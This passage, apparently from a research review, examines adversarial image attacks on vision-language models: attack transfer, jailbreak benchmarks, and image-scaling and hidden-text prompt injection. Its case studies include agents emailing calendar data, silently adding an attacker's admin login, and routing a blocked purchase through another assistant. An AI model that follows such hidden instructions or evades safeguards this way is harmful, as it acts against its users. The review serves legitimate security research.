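| Model | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 29.1 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8 | 81.6 |
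| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6 | 85.7 |
| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2 | 77.1 |

The average includes Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5, which Nie and colleagues describe as open-weight. The four closed models in the table average 81%, so leaving out the open ones doesn't weaken the result. Chance doesn't explain it either, because two older attacks averaged 2.1% and 0.6% in the same test.

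M-Attack's original success rates were even higher, at 95% on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but Li and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.3 as a success. They also listed keywords for each target picture by hand, and GPT-4o's description matched all of them in only 13% of cases, so many of the successes were loose matches. At the time, M-Attack succeeded much less often on Claude, at 29% on Claude 3.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7. It later reached 43% on Claude 4.6 under Nie and colleagues' stricter rule, so newer versions of a model aren't necessarily harder to fool.

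Reasoning before answering didn't protect the models. In Nie and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning. Li and colleagues had found similar results with earlier reasoning models, and they suggest that such models reason only in words, after the attack has already damaged the picture's meaning.

None of these successes is a jailbreak. A model that describes a lake as a market has made a mistake, but it hasn't answered a request it should refuse. Such mistakes can still do harm. When Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to flag unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones, it caught 76% of the unaltered pictures and 9% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 66% to 1%. A website that uses either model to screen uploads could let through pictures it means to block.

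This kind of attack is also hard to turn into a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a lake so that Claude mistakes it for a bomb, then asks how to build the object in the picture. Claude has as much reason to refuse as it would with a real photograph of a bomb, so the alteration helps the attacker only if a separate filter inspects the picture and detects only the lake.

The disguise is more useful for prompt injection, because the victim sees nothing suspicious. But the picture then has to convey an instruction, which rarely worked for Shayegani and colleagues. Computing a picture that makes a model produce an exact command doesn't solve this problem if the picture has to transfer to a different model. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Bailey and colleagues tried to make their image hijacks transfer by computing them on two VLMs at once, and failed.

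### What models have in common

Companies train their image encoders on different pictures, but the encoders all learn roughly which pictures show similar things, since every useful VLM has to recognise things like markets. An alteration that makes three CLIP encoders represent a picture of a lake as a market therefore has a good chance of working on a fourth encoder that the attacker has never seen. Nie and colleagues found some direct evidence for this similarity when they compared two CLIP encoders with the encoders of two open VLMs. The later stages of these encoders grouped pictures by resemblance in similar ways. Researchers can't make this comparison with closed encoders, but the attack's success on closed models suggests that their encoders are similar too.

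A jailbreak image is less likely to transfer because it has to produce visual tokens that make a particular language model stop refusing, and nothing in training makes two models stop refusing in response to the same odd pattern. Gupta and colleagues' result fits this account, since two connectors can use completely different numbers to represent "market" to their own language models.

If this account is right, attacks should transfer less well when they depend on fine detail. *JECA^2* (2026) offers a test, with an attack on models that judge whether a picture is a forgery. The attack, computed on specialised open models, succeeded in 38.5% of attempts on another specialised model but only 12% to 18% on closed general-purpose ones. Random noise succeeded in 2.7%. The paper describes transfer to closed services as limited. Forged pictures often differ from real ones only in faint traces, and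 two encoders can agree on what a picture shows while responding differently to those traces.

Developers also train nearly all VLMs to read text, which is why typographic attacks work across many models, including the closed ones Gallivanone and colleagues tested in *PHANTOM*. UltraBreak's images seem to benefit from this ability to read too. When Cui and colleagues required the images to keep working when shifted or rotated, letter-like shapes appeared in the noise, and the researchers believe these shapes help the images transfer. Attack images may therefore look more like typographic attacks as attackers make them rely more on features that all models can see.

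### Withholding a model when older encoders are public

Withholding a new model's weights offers little protection against attacks that change what the model sees. In Nie and colleagues' tests, O-Attack succeeded an average of 77% of the time against the four models they call open-weight and 81% against GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It took about four minutes per picture on one consumer graphics card and sent nothing to the target until the picture was ready, so the provider had no failed attempts to notice. Even with a single CLIP encoder, it succeeded 60% of the time on six of the models.

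Because CLIP is already public, publishing another encoder like it probably makes little difference to these attacks. O-Attack's success rate on the six models rose from 60% to 81% when it used three encoders instead of one, but adding a fourth raised it only to 82%.

Withholding a model's weights still seems to help against computed jailbreaks, given Lin and colleagues' low success rates on GPT-5 and Claude. It can help even if other companies release theirs. Schaeffer and colleagues had free access to dozens of open VLMs, but even attacking eight at once didn't let them jailbreak a ninth that was different enough.

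*Jailbreak Connectivity* suggests that a larger open surrogate or a better method could weaken the protection a provider gets from withholding a model's weights. So far, though, attacks have improved much faster against open models than against the leading closed ones. The protection is real but may be temporary, and it only works against attackers who use computed jailbreaks, when readable text might serve them better.

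### Publishing a close sibling of a closed model

A company might publish one version of a VLM, train it further and offer the improved version only through an API. The published version is then a far better surrogate for the API version than an unrelated model would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much this kinship matters, using VLMs that all started with the same encoder, language model and untrained connector. They created an attack image on one VLM and tried it on the others. The harm score in the table is Claude 3 Opus's rating of the answers, from 0% to 100%.

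| How the target differed from the attacked model | Harm score with the image |
|---|---|
| Not at all | About 87.5% |
| Extra training data | 40% to 60%, up from about 15% |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | About 40%, up from about 30% |
| Connector trained alone before the joint training | No transfer |

Publishing a closely related model therefore raises the risk to the closed model, by an amount that depends on how the two differ. With extra training data, the attack image kept much of its effect. With longer training on the same data, the effect faded gradually and was nearly gone after three passes. Changing the order of training eliminated the effect, even though both models started from the same components.

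Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that training the connector alone first is equivalent to giving it a different starting point for joint training. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that VLMs differ most in their connectors. A shared name or language model is therefore a poor guide to whether two VLMs are similar enough for an image attack to transfer between them.

An attack image transfers better when it is built on several sibling models than on one. When Schaeffer and colleagues built an image to attack eight siblings at once and tried it on a ninth, the harm score came close to its maximum. The exception was again the model whose connector had been trained alone first, which resisted even this attack. A company that publishes several snapshots from a training run, as researchers sometimes ask, may therefore expose the private model at the end of the run more than if it published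 only one.

Gupta and colleagues saw the same pattern in text-only models. They fine-tuned one Llama 3 model into a dozen variants and found that attacks on the internal representations transferred well between them. This finding is also relevant to how attacks pass from a base model to its derivatives. The variants' representations were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while those of unrelated models scored below 0.05. Measuring this similarity might be a quick way to judge whether a planned release is too close to a private model. But some unrelated models scored as high as 0.99 on another common measure of similarity, and Gupta and colleagues warn that neither measure is proven to predict transfer.

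All the siblings in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments were small research models without a provider's filters. The two models in a commercial pair might also differ in size and safety training. Because a company has the weights of both, it can compute jailbreak images on the model it plans to publish and test them on the one it intends to keep private before the release. If the images work, retraining the private model's connector from a new starting point might stop them, judging by the sibling that resisted. Retraining wouldn't stop typographic attacks, or images computed on CLIP to make the model misidentify what they show.

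## Are closed models harder to jailbreak with images than open ones?

On average, closed models resist ready-made image attacks somewhat better than open ones. But the two groups overlap a great deal, and the order can reverse under a different attack. The best recent evidence comes from *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone and colleagues, June 2026), which reports results for fifteen models.

### The same attacks on fifteen models

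They generated the attacks on six open models, starting from a list of 7,826 harmful requests. For each of five attack methods, they picked 1,100 attacks, 20 for each of 55 kinds of harm, and tried them on nine open models and six closed ones. The open models were the six used to generate the attacks, plus Google's Gemma 4, LLaVA 1.6 and Mistral's Ministral 3. They judged the replies with a public classifier that Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) released with *HarmMetric Eval*. When a closed model returned an empty reply, probably because of a provider's filter, they counted the attack as a failure.

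Three of the five methods put the request in the picture as text. The flowchart attack draws it as a diagram. MML scrambles it and adds a typed puzzle that leads the model to unscramble it. CS-DJ splits it into three milder requests and places pictures of them among nine unrelated photographs. The other two rely more on the typed message. BAP pairs a computed picture with a message that another AI model rewrites until the target complies. In IDEATOR, an AI model writes both the message and the description of a matching picture over several turns.

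The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The two group columns are plain averages of the models' scores.

| Attack | Nine open models | Six closed models | Gemma-4-26B (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 42 | 32 | 22 | 49 | 44 |
| IDEATOR | 41 | 31 | 27 | 38 | 33 |
| MML | 86 | 46 | 96 | 85 | 3 |
| Flowchart | 69 | 62 | 19 | 71 | 63 |
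| CS-DJ | 55 | 77 | 51 | 83 | 75 |
| All five | 58 | 50 | 43 | 65 | 43 |

Whether closed models are harder to jailbreak than open ones depends on the attack method. With MML, Gemma complied 96% of the time and Opus 4.7 only 3%. With CS-DJ, all six closed models complied more often than Gemma, between 66% and 83% of the time. Over all five methods, Gemma had the lowest (best) score of the fifteen models, followed closely by Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 did worse than every open model except GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral 3, which scored 74% and 75%.

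BAP's 49% success rate on GPT-5.5 doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor transfer of computed jailbreak pictures to other closed models. BAP also uses a carefully rewritten message, and the success rate doesn't separate the message's effect from the picture's.

Gallivanone and colleagues describe using the same 1,100 attacks on every model, but some of the percentages in the MML row don't fit that design. For example, one category should contain 80 attacks, so every score in it should be a multiple of 1.25%, but Gemma's score is 95.56%, which would fit 43 successes out of 45. Among the closed models, only GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 have MML scores that fit the stated design. This makes smaller differences in the row less trustworthy, but different samples can't explain the gap between Gemma and Opus 4.7, because Gemma complied at least 90% of the time in every category and Opus 4.7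 never more than 10%.

### How a model changes from one version to the next

*PHANTOM* covers three successive versions of Claude Opus. Again the figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 8 | 44 | 39 |
| IDEATOR | 9 | 33 | 26 |
| MML | 56 | 3 | 15 |
| Flowchart | 71 | 63 | 67 |
| CS-DJ | 78 | 75 | 78 |
| All five | 44 | 43 | 45 |

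Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, MML nearly stopped working and BAP became more than five times as successful, while the average success rate hardly changed. A company that built a product on Opus 4.6 and tested it with BAP would have had good reason to feel safe, but no longer would after upgrading to 4.7.

Gallivanone and colleagues don't explain the changes, and the fall in MML's success rate can't be attributed with confidence to a deliberate patch because several things changed at once. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, the new version splits text into pieces differently and produces longer reasoning at its higher settings. It also has new cybersecurity safeguards, although CS-DJ still succeeded in 95% of *PHANTOM*'s cybersecurity attacks on Opus 4.7.

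A filter can cause this kind of drop without any change to the model. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) put thirteen published defences around GPT-4o, one at a time. One, QGuard, cut MML's success from 57% to 0.1%, but CS-DJ's only from 23% to 19%. Six others changed MML's success by no more than about a percentage point. So MML may be easy to block with a filter that happens to suit it. Outsiders can't tell whether such a filter caused the drop with Opus 4.7 or the model itself learned to recognise the puzzle.

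All five attack methods succeeded more often on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4. The average success rate rose from 52% to 65%, and BAP's rose from 16% to 49%. The average also rose between two open models of the same size, from 51% on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to 58% on Qwen3.6. Most of that increase came from the three methods that put text in pictures. One of them, CS-DJ, went from 49% to 69%, while BAP and IDEATOR became slightly less successful.

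Human judges have found similar reversals. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 prompts, half of them with images, to two generations of four model families and had people rate the answers. On the prompts with images, the jailbreak success rate rose from 7% on GPT-4o to 27% on GPT-5, and from under 3% on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 72% to 50% on Mistral's Pixtral models, whose weights are public. Different panels rated the two generations, but a stricter second panel can't explain why success rose on some models and fell on others. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often than the older ones. Ford and colleagues used every model through an API, so they couldn't tell whether the changes came from training or from filters.

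### What distorts the comparison

The open models in *PHANTOM* were at a disadvantage because Gallivanone and colleagues had generated the attacks on six of the nine. Those six complied 61% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the other three. The difference is in the expected direction, but three models, with rates ranging from 43% to 75%, are too few to measure it well.

The closed models had the advantage of filters, since the researchers ran the open ones on their own machines without any. Claude Opus returned empty replies most often and GPT least often, so filters may explain part of Claude's lead over GPT. A filter may also have affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with MML. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in four categories, including privacy and crime, but 93% of the time for intellectual property and 94% for topics such as medical and financial advice. A filter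 that blocks certain subjects could produce such a sharp split, but so could a fault in the test.

A model also scores worse if it attempts a helpful answer, because a long, mostly harmless response with some harmful material in it contains more for the judge to mark down than a one-sentence refusal. Gallivanone and colleagues think this partly explains why Gemma scored better than many closed models.

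Weak models can also look safe because they don't understand the attack. CS-DJ succeeded only 6% of the time on LLaVA 1.6, but this was the oldest and probably least capable model in the group, so safety training is an unlikely explanation. In a side experiment, translating attacks into Farsi cut the success rate from 60% to 10% on DeepSeek-VL2 but raised it from 46% to 53% on Gemma 4. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek-VL2 could no longer follow the request, although it may instead refuse more in unfamiliar languages. Since closed models tend to be more capable, attacks that involve a puzzle may make them look less safe than plain requests would.

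Then there is the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what its mistakes do to a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected result is

$$\text{reported rate} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models each give harmful answers exactly half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second model, the measured rate is 60%. The judge's errors account for the entire 14-point gap, which is larger than the gap between open and closed models in *PHANTOM*.

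Automated judges do make such errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for about 6,600 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful. On a balanced selection of these, four other judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with both the attack and the model. The selection was hard because it left out plain refusals, which judges seldom get wrong. It also covered only text attacks on open models, and *PHANTOM*'s judge wasn't among the four. But the BAP attack used that judge's verdicts to decide when to rewrite its message, so some of the resulting attacks may be better at getting answers the judge wrongly marks as harmful than at getting harmful answers.

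None of this can explain the gap between 96% and 3%, but it does mean that the overall figures of 58% and 50% are too close to show that closed models are safer.

### Two other comparisons

Jia and colleagues tried eight attacks on five closed and five open models. They counted an answer as a success only if it was harmful, matched the request and was fairly detailed. FigStep, the simple typographic attack from 2023, succeeded 4% to 24% of the time on the closed models and 28% to 51% on the open ones. MML succeeded more often on the closed models, averaging 31% compared with 25% on the open ones.

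Much of the reversal comes from models that failed to solve the puzzle. MML succeeded 0.3% of the time on DeepSeek-VL2, whose answers scored 1.2 out of 5 for matching the request. In *PHANTOM*, the same attack succeeded 76% of the time on DeepSeek-VL2. On Kimi-VL, it succeeded 10% of the time in the first study and 87% in *PHANTOM*. The studies used different requests, versions of the puzzle and judges, so their success rates can't sensibly be compared.

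Closed models did better against the plainer attacks in *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *MMJailBench* combined 272 harmful requests with six styles of wording and five kinds of picture, such as a forged permit or an identity card. It presented each combination once with typed instructions and once with the instructions in an image, for 16,320 tests per model. GPT-5 complied in 2% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 9%, while the eight models listed as open complied in 20% to 72%. GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own, but that doesn't account for Claude's score.

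The list of eight "proprietary-access" models includes GLM-4.6V and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. As listed, the averages are 52% for open models and 39% for closed ones. With those two moved to the open group, the averages are 53% and 32%. Much of the drop in the closed average comes from GLM-4.6V, which was the most vulnerable of all sixteen models, at 78%.

Putting the instructions in an image didn't generally help the attacker. Across the sixteen models, the instructions succeeded 51% of the time when typed and 41% when put in an image. A model that scores high on a test like this may therefore just be easy to jailbreak, rather than especially vulnerable to images.

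Together with *PHANTOM*, these results suggest that the leading closed models resist familiar attacks better than open models do, but lose much of that advantage when the attacker scrambles or scatters the request. This reading is tentative because the studies used different model versions and judges.

### Release policy or safety training?

Google makes both open models (Gemma) and closed ones (Gemini), which allows a comparison within one company. Gemma 3 was usually easier to jailbreak than Gemini. In Jia and colleagues' tests, for example, FigStep succeeded 28% of the time on Gemma 3 and 16% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues measured FigStep success rates of 67% on a smaller Gemma 3 and 31% on Gemini 3 Flash. In *PHANTOM*, however, Gemma 4 resisted every method except MML better than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, four of the five in all, even though it ran without filters.

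Google published the weights of both Gemma generations, so the release policy can't explain why Gemma caught up. Better safety training is the more likely reason. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that text attacks also became less successful, falling from a 34% success rate on Gemma 3 to 12% on Gemma 4. The paper's hypothesis is that adding image input had disrupted Gemma 3's earlier safety training. The comparison with Gemini is harder to interpret because the models differ in size and ability.

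Alibaba's models also show that whether a model is open or closed predicts little about how easily it can be jailbroken. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the small open Qwen3-VL-8B complied 20% of the time and the closed Qwen3-VL-Plus 62%. But when Jia and colleagues tested the FigStep attack, it succeeded 14% of the time against the closed model and 31% against a larger open Qwen3-VL.

A developer can therefore publish a model's weights and still train it to resist ready-made attacks as well as a leading closed model does. But these tests leave out attacks that use the weights. BAP succeeded 22% of the time on Gemma 4 with pictures and messages prepared on other models, so that figure doesn't measure how well Gemma would resist pictures computed on Gemma itself. Users of Opus 4.7 can't compute pictures on it that way because its weights aren't public, even though the two models' average scores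 are almost the same.

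## How are image flaws found when the weights are withheld?

People can't compute attack images from a closed model's weights, but they can still upload images and see what happens. This tests the whole product, including the software that resizes the image, the filters, and the tools the model can use. Some of the best-documented image flaws since 2025 were found this way.

### What an outsider can learn

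An outsider with API access can send the same picture many times with small changes. For example, fading the lettering a little more each time shows how faint text can get before the model stops reading it. Carefully chosen pictures can also reveal how the provider's software changes an image before the model receives it. Labunets and colleagues showed in 2025 that an API that offers fine-tuning can leak further signals useful to attackers.

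Outsiders can't see the visual tokens or compute gradients, and often can't tell whether the model or a filter caused a refusal, so there are some flaws they can't find. Lukas Aichberger and colleagues altered ordinary-looking pictures, such as a photograph of a celebrity, so that an agent would take them as a command to share its user's personal data. Aichberger told Scientific American that designing the attack required access to the language model inside the agent. Outsiders don't have that access to a closed agent, so the absence of reports of such pictures is only weak evidence that none exist.

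### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Many products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, while the user sees the full-size version. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that an attacker can exploit this with a picture that looks harmless at full size but displays written instructions once shrunk.

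Image-scaling attacks are older than VLMs. Bentham's Gaze's *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (2021) describes how Xiao and colleagues made a picture of sheep turn into a wolf when scaled in 2019. Attackers could use such pictures to make older systems misidentify what they showed. Because VLMs can read, the hidden picture can now contain written instructions.

If a product shrinks a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750, each new pixel replaces 16 old ones. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, keeps one pixel from each group of 16 and discards the other 15. An attacker who changes only the pixels that are kept, about 6% of the photograph, controls the entire image the model receives.

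Other methods blend neighbouring pixels. Bicubic interpolation computes the brightness *y* of each new pixel from the brightness of 16 old ones:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i x_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i = 1$$

The weights *w* are far from equal. In a common version, when the new pixel falls in the middle of the group, the four central pixels have weights of about 0.32 each and the other twelve have weights close to zero. Raising the brightness of those four by 40 makes the new pixel about 51 brighter but raises the group's average brightness at full size by only 10. Trail of Bits used this imbalance to hide text in the dark parts of a picture. Shrinking the picture turned the dark background red, which made the black letters visible.

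The attacker has to know which method the product uses, because each one requires a different picture. Common software libraries also implement the same method slightly differently. Trail of Bits tested for these differences from outside with pictures of checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges. Each method distorts these patterns in its own way, for instance by blurring an edge or adding faint ripples beside it. The distortions were usually enough to identify both the method and the library.

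The attack worked on Google's Gemini through its website, its API and the Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for programmers. It also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Google's service for developers; on Google Assistant on an Android phone; and on Genspark, another company's AI product. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture to the user, which made the attack harder to notice. Trail of Bits says the flaw extends well beyond these products, but it published demonstrations without success rates, so readers can't tell from its account how reliable the attack is.

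In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the Gemini CLI a harmless-looking picture, and the tool emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker without asking the user to confirm. It sent the data through Zapier, a service that connects apps. Google replied that this depended on a non-default setting. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for Zapier's connection, which sets the Gemini CLI to trust every Zapier action. Both can be right, since following one company's standard instructions can switch off another company's safeguard. Google's reply also addresses only the theft, but the hidden text reached the model on the other products too, regardless of the Zapier setting.

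Trail of Bits lists the work as a 2025 disclosure concerning Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark, but its article gives no dates for the report or for any repair. Tecnobits' *Orders in a photo*, a less authoritative source, says the researchers reported the flaw privately through 0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024 to reward people who find flaws in generative AI. It also says nobody had found evidence of real attacks. Along with the article, Trail of Bits released a free tool for making such pictures, which helps developers test their products but also saves attackers some work.

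Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a product must change a picture, it should show the user the version the model will get, even in a command-line tool. The company argues that looking for the safest shrinking method is a poor substitute, because attackers aren't limited to the three methods it tested. Its main recommendation, which applies to all prompt injection, is that text in a picture should never trigger a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it.

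Publishing Gemini's weights would not have revealed this flaw, because it lay in the software that prepared the picture. Developers of open models usually publish their resizing code too, so an outsider could read the method instead of inferring it. But a company that builds a product on an open model may also shrink pictures before they reach that code, and outsiders would then have to test the product as they would a closed one.

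### Instructions in screenshots and code repositories

Brave, which makes a web browser, found another way to show the model text that the user can't see. It tested Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the AI company Perplexity. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes hiding instructions in a web picture as faint light blue text on yellow. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked the assistant about it, the assistant treated the hidden text as a command and could use the browser's tools to carry it out.

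This is dangerous because the assistant acts with the user's own logins. Browsers normally stop one website from reading or controlling another, but an assistant that follows instructions in a picture on a forum can open the user's bank or email in another tab. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers keep such assistants separate from ordinary browsing and let them open sites or read email only when the user asks. Brave competes with Perplexity and was building a similar assistant, which gave it a commercial interest in the subject but also reason to understand the problem.

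The code for Perplexity's Comet browser isn't public, so the researchers who tested it couldn't tell whether it extracted the text from the screenshot with separate software or let the model read the screenshot directly. The attack works either way, but the difference matters for explaining the flaw. Perplexity can check extracted text for commands before the model receives it, but has no such text to check if the model reads the pixels itself.

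Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, gave notice of publication the next day, and published the details on 21 October. That day it also disclosed a flaw in another browser, Fellou, which it had reported 62 days earlier. Fellou passed a page's visible text to its model as soon as the user asked to visit it, so an attacker didn't have to hide the instructions. Brave temporarily withheld details of a flaw in a third browser, Opera Neon, at the maker's request.

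The security company DeepKeep reported a similar attack on coding assistants, described in IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026). The company put instructions in pictures stored in public code repositories, for instance as white text on a white background. In one test, a developer pointed the assistant to such a repository and asked it to add a simple information page to a website. Without telling the developer, the assistant also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use.

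The attack worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5. DeepKeep says that some of the models would refuse the same instruction if it were given as ordinary text. Tilting or distorting the lettering got it past scanners that extract text from images, but the models could still read it. DeepKeep told both companies about the attack. It also sells protection against such attacks, and the article says that success rates varied between models but doesn't give them. This is therefore good evidence that the flaw existed, but not of how often an attacker would succeed.

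Hidden text on web pages causes the same problem without an image. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, researchers at the security company Zenity got OpenAI's Atlas browser to message every contact in a user's WhatsApp account. They found that the browser's filters caught only threats in English, which they could discover by trial and error without seeing the filters' code. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing an Amazon purchase, but Atlas then had Amazon's shopping assistant complete it. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026 and presented them at the Black Hat security conference that summer.

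None of these attacks needed a model's weights. Even Trail of Bits computed its images from public resizing formulas. Withholding the weights therefore did little to stop outsiders from finding the attacks, and would have done just as little to stop criminals.

### What gets in the way of outside testing

Closed models are harder to test for jailbreaks than for prompt injection, because a researcher studying jailbreaks has to send the kind of request that providers watch for, often hundreds of times. Prompt injection can be tested harmlessly by setting up a dummy account and making the assistant leak a fake calendar.

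Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service, and how they enforce them, discourage good-faith safety research. Rules meant to stop misuse also apply to researchers who imitate it to find a system's flaws (red teaming), and some of them fear that a company will suspend their accounts or take legal action.

The risk of being banned was one reason Cui and colleagues tried only milder requests on closed models. For these models, they also changed the words the model had to begin its answer with, to avoid filters that look for suspicious keywords. Their results on open and closed models therefore come from different tests.

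Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, mainly hinder attacks that search by trial and error. At 60 requests a minute, someone who changed a small picture one value at a time would need about 42 hours to make a single small improvement. Trail of Bits and Brave did not need such a search because they were looking for mistakes in how a product handles pictures.

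Closed models also change while people are studying them. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) pointed out that companies frequently update deployed models. *PHANTOM*'s results for successive versions of Claude Opus show how much an update can change a model's results. If a provider withdraws an older version, outsiders can no longer repeat tests on it. A provider can also change a filter without renaming the model, and an attack that stops working may then look like a mistake by the person who reported it. Downloaded copies of an open model don't change this way.

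### How providers search for flaws themselves

A provider can use the weights, send unlimited requests and test a model before the public gets it. It can also switch its safeguards off and on, which outsiders can't do. Anthropic tested both settings in late 2025 on the browser extension that lets Claude operate web pages. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and adapted its approach as it went. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

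| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The earlier safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, while the improved ones prevented more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. An outsider testing the finished extension could have measured only one of the three columns at any time, so could not have told how much of the protection came from the model. Even at the lowest rate, if each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

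Tests of computer use are more relevant to images, because an agent that operates a computer usually works from screenshots. The blog SuperAlign, citing Anthropic's evaluations, reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in this setting. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those two percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the sample may have been very small. Some scenarios also seem much harder to attack than others, because if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in practically every case well before the 200th attempt.

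Later models did far better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the system card (the developer's report on its tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives single-attempt success rates for computer use with and without extended thinking, which lets the model reason at greater length.

| Model | With extended thinking (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
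| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card that Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by Gray Swan, an outside security company, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5.

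Zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out successful attacks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with that result. They aren't a random sample, because testers can include only the kinds of attack they have thought of. For example, SuperAlign reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting, but DeepKeep got two other Claude models of about the same age to follow instructions in pictures in code repositories. The models and tasks differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a coding test that used only typed injections would have missed DeepKeep's attack however often the testers ran it.

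Tests are more realistic when the attackers adapt. Google DeepMind (2025) tried several simple defences for Gemini, such as rephrasing incoming text or screening it with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into safe and unsafe. These defences showed promise against attackers who didn't change their approach, and Google then designed further tests around attackers who did. Anthropic goes beyond automated attackers with a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Its system cards now have a section on the bounty alongside the tests of coding, computer use and browser use. A bounty can turn up attacks that the company's own staff didn't think of, though only from people who accept its terms.

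### Protecting and coordinating outside researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies offer researchers two "safe harbours". The legal one is a promise not to sue them for honest safety research, and the technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that the commitments would cover research on closed models even when it exposes the company to criticism. In return, researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service.

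The legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers, is easier to keep than the technical one, a promise not to suspend their accounts. A company has time to look into a researcher's conduct before it sues, but its monitoring system may have to react within minutes to an account that uploads 100 strange pictures with requests about weapons. At that point the company may be unable to tell a researcher from a criminal. Waiting to find out gives criminals more time, but suspending the account first cuts researchers off in the middle of an experiment. Companies could reduce the problem by approving researchers in advance, but they would then be deciding who gets to test them, and researchers would still not have the weights under either safe harbour.

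The same group widened its proposals in 2025. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a paper by 34 people from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. Longpre (2025) presented the paper as *Position* at a machine-learning conference. The paper proposes that companies run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and give researchers legal protection. It also proposes a shared system that sends each report to everyone the flaw may affect, because many flaws work on more than one company's models.

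That system would be useful for image flaws because the same flaw can affect several companies' models. Nie and colleagues' altered pictures worked on models from many companies, so a private report to one company would leave the others' users exposed. Trail of Bits likewise found the scaling flaw in products from two companies and expected to find it in many more. However, each additional person who receives a report could leak the flaw before it is fixed. Companies also have no common practice for how long to wait before publishing. Brave published 20 days after telling Perplexity, while Zenity gave its conference talk about seven months after reporting to OpenAI.

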